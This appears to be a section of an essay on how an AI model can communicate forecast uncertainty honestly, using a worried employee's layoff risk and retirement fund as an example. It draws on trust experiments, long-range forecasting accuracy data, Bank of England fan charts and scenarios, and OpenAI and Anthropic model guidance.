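*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that stating a figure's uncertainty lowered people's trust in the figure and its source only slightly. In five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, some participants read a figure alone and others read it with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. Both additions made people see the figure as less certain, and the verbal warnings caused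 most of the loss of trust. These results may reassure a developer who worries that people will stop trusting an assistant that gives such wide ranges.

Those experiments used facts, such as unemployment figures, not predictions. A range from $39,000 to $154,000 is also far wider than the margin of error on an official statistic, so the effect on trust could be larger. But a single figure of $77,000 for 2036 would almost certainly turn out wrong, and the employee couldn't tell how wrong it might be.

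### What the news changed

The fund's fall was not unusual. In this model, the fund falls by 6% or more in about one month out of thirteen, so someone who holds it for ten years should expect about nine such months. The employee still lost $3,000, and an honest assistant has to acknowledge that the loss carries forward into later balances.

| Chance that the fund is worth at least $50,000 at the end of | 2027 | 2036 |
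|---|---|---|
| On 1 January | 62% | 82% |
| On 1 February, after the 6% fall | 46% | 79% |

The same $3,000 lowers the first figure by 16 points and the second by 3. The expected return from 1 February onwards hasn't changed.

If the fund raised its yearly fee by 0.8 percentage points, the change would hardly show in the next monthly statement, but the employee would have nearly 8% less at the end of 2036, a bigger loss than January's.

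The layoff estimates also moved by ordinary amounts. If information arrived evenly, the three January estimates would typically move by about 17, 13 and 8 points in a month. They rose by 5, 10 and 10 points, in a month that included quarterly results. The assistant can mention that the changes were ordinary, but only alongside the new estimates, because an ordinary rise can still leave the risk high enough to act on.

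### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Few people have made scored forecasts more than a few years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues collected some in 1988 and 1997, on nuclear proliferation and border changes. The table compares the Brier scores of these forecasts with the scores from always predicting the rate at which such events turned out to happen over that period. This is a tough standard, because no forecaster could have known those rates in advance.

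| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation: forecasters | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Nuclear proliferation: actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Border changes: forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Border changes: actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The forecasters scored worse at longer horizons on both subjects. Part of this was unavoidable, because rarer events are easier to score well on, and only 10% of the borders changed within five years, compared with 23% within 25. But for borders, the forecasters' advantage over simply predicting the actual frequency also shrank, from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. It didn't shrink this way for nuclear proliferation, where the 25-year forecasts were still clearly better than predicting the frequency.

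Long-range forecasts had some value even for border changes. Non-specialists gave an average chance of 41% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 14% to those that didn't. The five-year averages were 37% and 4%, a wider gap.

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, and few changes occurred. Layoffs at one company are probably harder to predict.

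Data from forecasting websites cover shorter horizons. On 798 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the community forecast had an average Brier score of 0.15 with less than a year left and 0.17 with more. The forecasts were well calibrated in the final year, but at longer horizons events happened less often than predicted. PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists, had the same bias. Its Brier scores improved with the horizon, from 0.162 for forecasts under a year to 0.140 for those over five years. But the long-range questions were different, and many were about unlikely events, which are easy to score well on, so the scores don't show that the distant future is easier to predict.

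This evidence supports keeping the 2029 estimate for the employee's question fairly close to how often similar companies cut jobs within three years, unless the assistant has a specific reason to depart from that rate. The assistant should also suspect that its distant estimates are too high, and check them against its own record. Averaging also helps with distant estimates, since Tetlock and colleagues found that combining several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years.

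### Fan charts and scenarios

A *fan chart* extends a line of past data into the future and surrounds it with shaded bands that widen over time. The Bank of England popularized the format with its inflation forecasts. A reader could get the fund's 80% ranges from the edges of such a chart.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting. According to investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake’s recommendations* (2024), he advised the Bank to drop fan charts, describe uncertainty more qualitatively, and add scenarios about topical risks to its central forecast. Aikman and Barwell (2026) summarised the reactions of academics, market economists and business analysts who follow the Bank. Some of the discussion was about questions the review had left open, including whether the Bank should publish its policymakers'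 preferred path of interest rates.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April set out three scenarios, after conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very hard to predict. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, pointed out that it contained no central forecast, though the February report had included one. In the mildest scenario, as described by Reuters (2026), energy prices follow the path implied by futures markets, households cut their spending more than usual, and inflation peaks a little above 3.5% at the end of 2026 before falling to a little below 2%.

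Scenarios have an advantage over fan charts because they connect the numbers to causes. A reader can watch energy prices to see which scenario is coming true, but a fan chart's shaded band doesn't show what would push inflation to its edge. Scenarios can also help with a decision when one choice suits all of them. For example, the Bank's policymakers voted 8–1 to leave the interest rate at 3.75% without agreeing on a central forecast.

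But the employee also needs to know how likely each scenario is. "If the customer has left, layoffs are likely" doesn't help much in deciding how much cash to hold if the employee doesn't know the probability that the customer has left. And the Bank based its change on expert advice and an unusual shock, not on a test of what readers understood.

An assistant can give both an overall probability and a probability for each scenario. In the layoff table, the two scenarios have equal weight, so the overall figure for 2029 is 60%, the average of 50% and 70%. The employee should use the 60% for a decision today. The scenario figures show how much one fact about the customer would change that estimate.

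### The full answer

With these changes, the answer on 1 February could read:

> There is about a 40% chance that your company announces layoffs this year, up from 30% in January. I'm assuming a 20% chance that your job would be among those cut, which makes the risk to you about 8%, up from 6%. If you tell me your role and how long you've been there, I may be able to improve on that 20%.
>
> | By the end of | Chance of layoffs | January estimate | Middle estimate for your $47,000 | 80% range for your $47,000 |
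> |---|---|---|---|---|
> | March 2027 | 15% | 10% | $47,000 | $44,000 to $52,000 |
> | 2027 | 40% | 30% | $49,000 | $40,000 to $60,000 |
> | 2029 | 60% | 50% | $54,000 | $38,000 to $78,000 |
> | 2036 | no estimate | no estimate | $77,000 | $39,000 to $154,000 |
>
> The fund figures are before inflation. There's a one-in-ten chance of ending below each range and a one-in-ten chance of ending above it.
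>
> The bad quarter raised the risk of layoffs at every date. The fund's fall cost you $3,000, but falls this large come about once a year, and this one is no reason to expect lower returns from here.
>
> It would help most to find out whether the customer behind the weak orders has left. If so, the chance of layoffs by the end of 2029 is nearer 70%. If the order is only late, it's nearer 50%. A change that lowers the fund's returns every year, such as a higher fee, would matter more than another bad month.
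>
> Will you need any of this money within the next year, including to live on if you lost your job? Only the first two rows are relevant to that part, and it may be better kept in cash.

The dates are fixed, so the employee can compare the table with a later one. All the figures for the fund come from one model, which keeps them consistent. The answer also gives the assumptions most likely to be wrong, so the employee can correct them.

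This answer is much longer than the poor one. On a phone, the first paragraph and the final question might be enough, with the table available on request. No experiment has tested this format with an AI assistant, though evidence supports some of its parts, mainly the use of numbers and ranges.

### Explaining a change in a later answer

Suppose the employee asks again on 1 April. The company has announced no layoffs and there has been no other news, so the chance for 2027 is now 25 out of the remaining 85, or 29%. The assistant could write: "In February I put the chance of layoffs this year at 40%. It's now 29%, because the company hadn't announced any by the end of March. The results due later this month could raise or lower it."

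The follow-up contains the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. Its last sentence is there because people who see two figures tend to expect the trend to continue. If the assistant has no record of its earlier answer, it should ask the employee for it or leave it out, rather than reconstruct a plausible figure. If the new answer differs from the old one by no more than repeated answers to the same question usually vary, the assistant should report no change.

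A forecast can change for reasons unrelated to the employer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that when OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer ones. An employee who returned to an old conversation and repeated a question could have got a different forecast without any news. A model's settings can also change. In early 2026 OpenAI unintentionally lowered one of the settings for how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering, and restored it on 4 February.

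If a product stores the information behind each forecast, its developer can tell how much of a change comes from a new model and how much from news. Suppose the old model forecast 29% on 1 April, and a new model forecasts 38% on 1 May. The developer runs the new model on the April information and gets 35%. The change of model then accounts for 6 points of the rise, and news since 1 April accounts for the other 3. Without this check, the employee would probably take all 9 points as bad news about the company.

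An assistant should be just as open about the errors it corrects. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) follows Bernanke's suggestion that staff should highlight significant forecast errors and their sources, especially errors that unexpected events can't explain. Likewise, an assistant that finds a mistake in its own calculation can tell the employee that the figure changed because of the mistake, not because of news. According to investingLive's summary, Bernanke also said that small quarterly updates may have slowed the Bank's recognition of larger structural changes, which is one more reason to correct an error all at once.

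### What developers tell their models to do

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could have serious consequences. OpenAI also lists predictions among the sources of uncertainty. All of this applies to the employee's case.

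By default, the assistant should express uncertainty in conversational language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer explicitly requests them. It may give ranges for quantities, such as $40,000 to $60,000 for the fund. If the employee only asks whether their job is in danger, answering with a 40% chance of layoffs is harder to justify under this default. "How likely are layoffs this year?" comes closer to an explicit request for a number.

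This default makes sense for many questions, such as the population of Paraguay, where adding "I'm 93% sure" is rarely useful. For dated events with money at stake, though, it leads the assistant back towards phrases like "serious possibility". The developer of a financial assistant can request percentages for every forecast, and so can a user.

OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score, where lower is better, gives the same order. If the event happens, forecasts of 90%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 10% score 0.01, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.81. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and those differences determine how confident an assistant should be. Going from 60% to 90% improves the score by 0.15 if the event happens and worsens it by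 0.45 if it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only when the true chance is above 75%.

OpenAI's 18 August 2026 update to the Model Spec added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", so the guidance has changed since the October 2025 version.

Anthropic's announcement of a new constitution for its Claude models is less specific. Anthropic wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty, speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It generally prefers explaining its reasons to laying down rules, and the announcement leaves open whether a forecast should be a percentage or a phrase. Both the full answer above and a frank answer in words would fit these aims.

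OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as partly a target for model behavior, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. A developer therefore still has to test whether the assistant's forecasts and wording match the guidance.

### Objections

Critics say numerical forecasts suggest more precision than anyone has. An employee may read "40%" as a measurement, even though it depends on a guess about one customer. This is a good reason to show the guess and round the forecast. Rounding 42% to 40% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, and if repeated answers vary by 5 percentage points, the second digit is mostly noise.

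Rounding is more dangerous near zero. Some forecasters studied by Tetlock and colleagues complained that steps of ten points didn't let them express small risks. A 3% chance of losing one's home is very different from no chance. An assistant can round to the nearest 5 points in the middle of the scale and to the nearest point, or finer, at the ends. If it replaces the number with "fairly likely", it is still guessing, but the employee will find it harder to see what it is claiming or to disagree with it.

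A second worry is that some people can't wait. Telling someone to look at 2036 is useless, or worse, if they need the money for rent in March, and the ten-year row doesn't support keeping that money in stocks. Suppose the employee has $10,000 in the fund and needs it by the end of 2027. If they leave it there, there is a one-in-ten chance that it will be worth less than about $8,600 by then. Moving it to cash gives up an expected gain of about $600, less whatever interest the cash earns. Many people would give that up for certainty, particularly since a recession could both cost them their job and lower the fund's value.

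The assistant can't know when the employee needs the money, so it has to ask, but it should give its answer in the same reply. OpenAI's guidance also favors giving a useful first answer alongside the question. The assistant shouldn't decide that the employee ought to be a long-term investor and arrange the figures to keep them in the fund. OpenAI's rules against steering users list selective emphasis as a form of steering. Showing every horizon and letting the employee pick the rows that matter to them is less paternalistic than showing only the short term or only the long term.

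Calm wording can also hide important news. An assistant could truthfully call the rise from 30% to 40% ordinary in size, but an employee with no savings outside the fund might rightly start looking for another job at 40%. OpenAI forbids even white lies meant to make a user feel better, and it forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An assistant that mentioned the ordinary size of the move but left out the 40% would be withholding such information.

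If the employer announces that it can't pay its debts due in March, the chance of layoffs by the end of March might rise from 15% to 85%. The assistant should open with the new estimate and what the employee can do this week, and give the fund's ten-year range later or not at all. It therefore shouldn't use a template that always ends by reassuring people about the long run.

The opposite mistake is to match the user's alarm. The employee may write that they feel sick with worry, and remarks like this can shift a model's estimates even when they contain no information about the company. The worry is a good reason to use a kinder tone and ask about their savings, but the assistant should put the chance of layoffs at 40% whether they sound frightened or cheerful.
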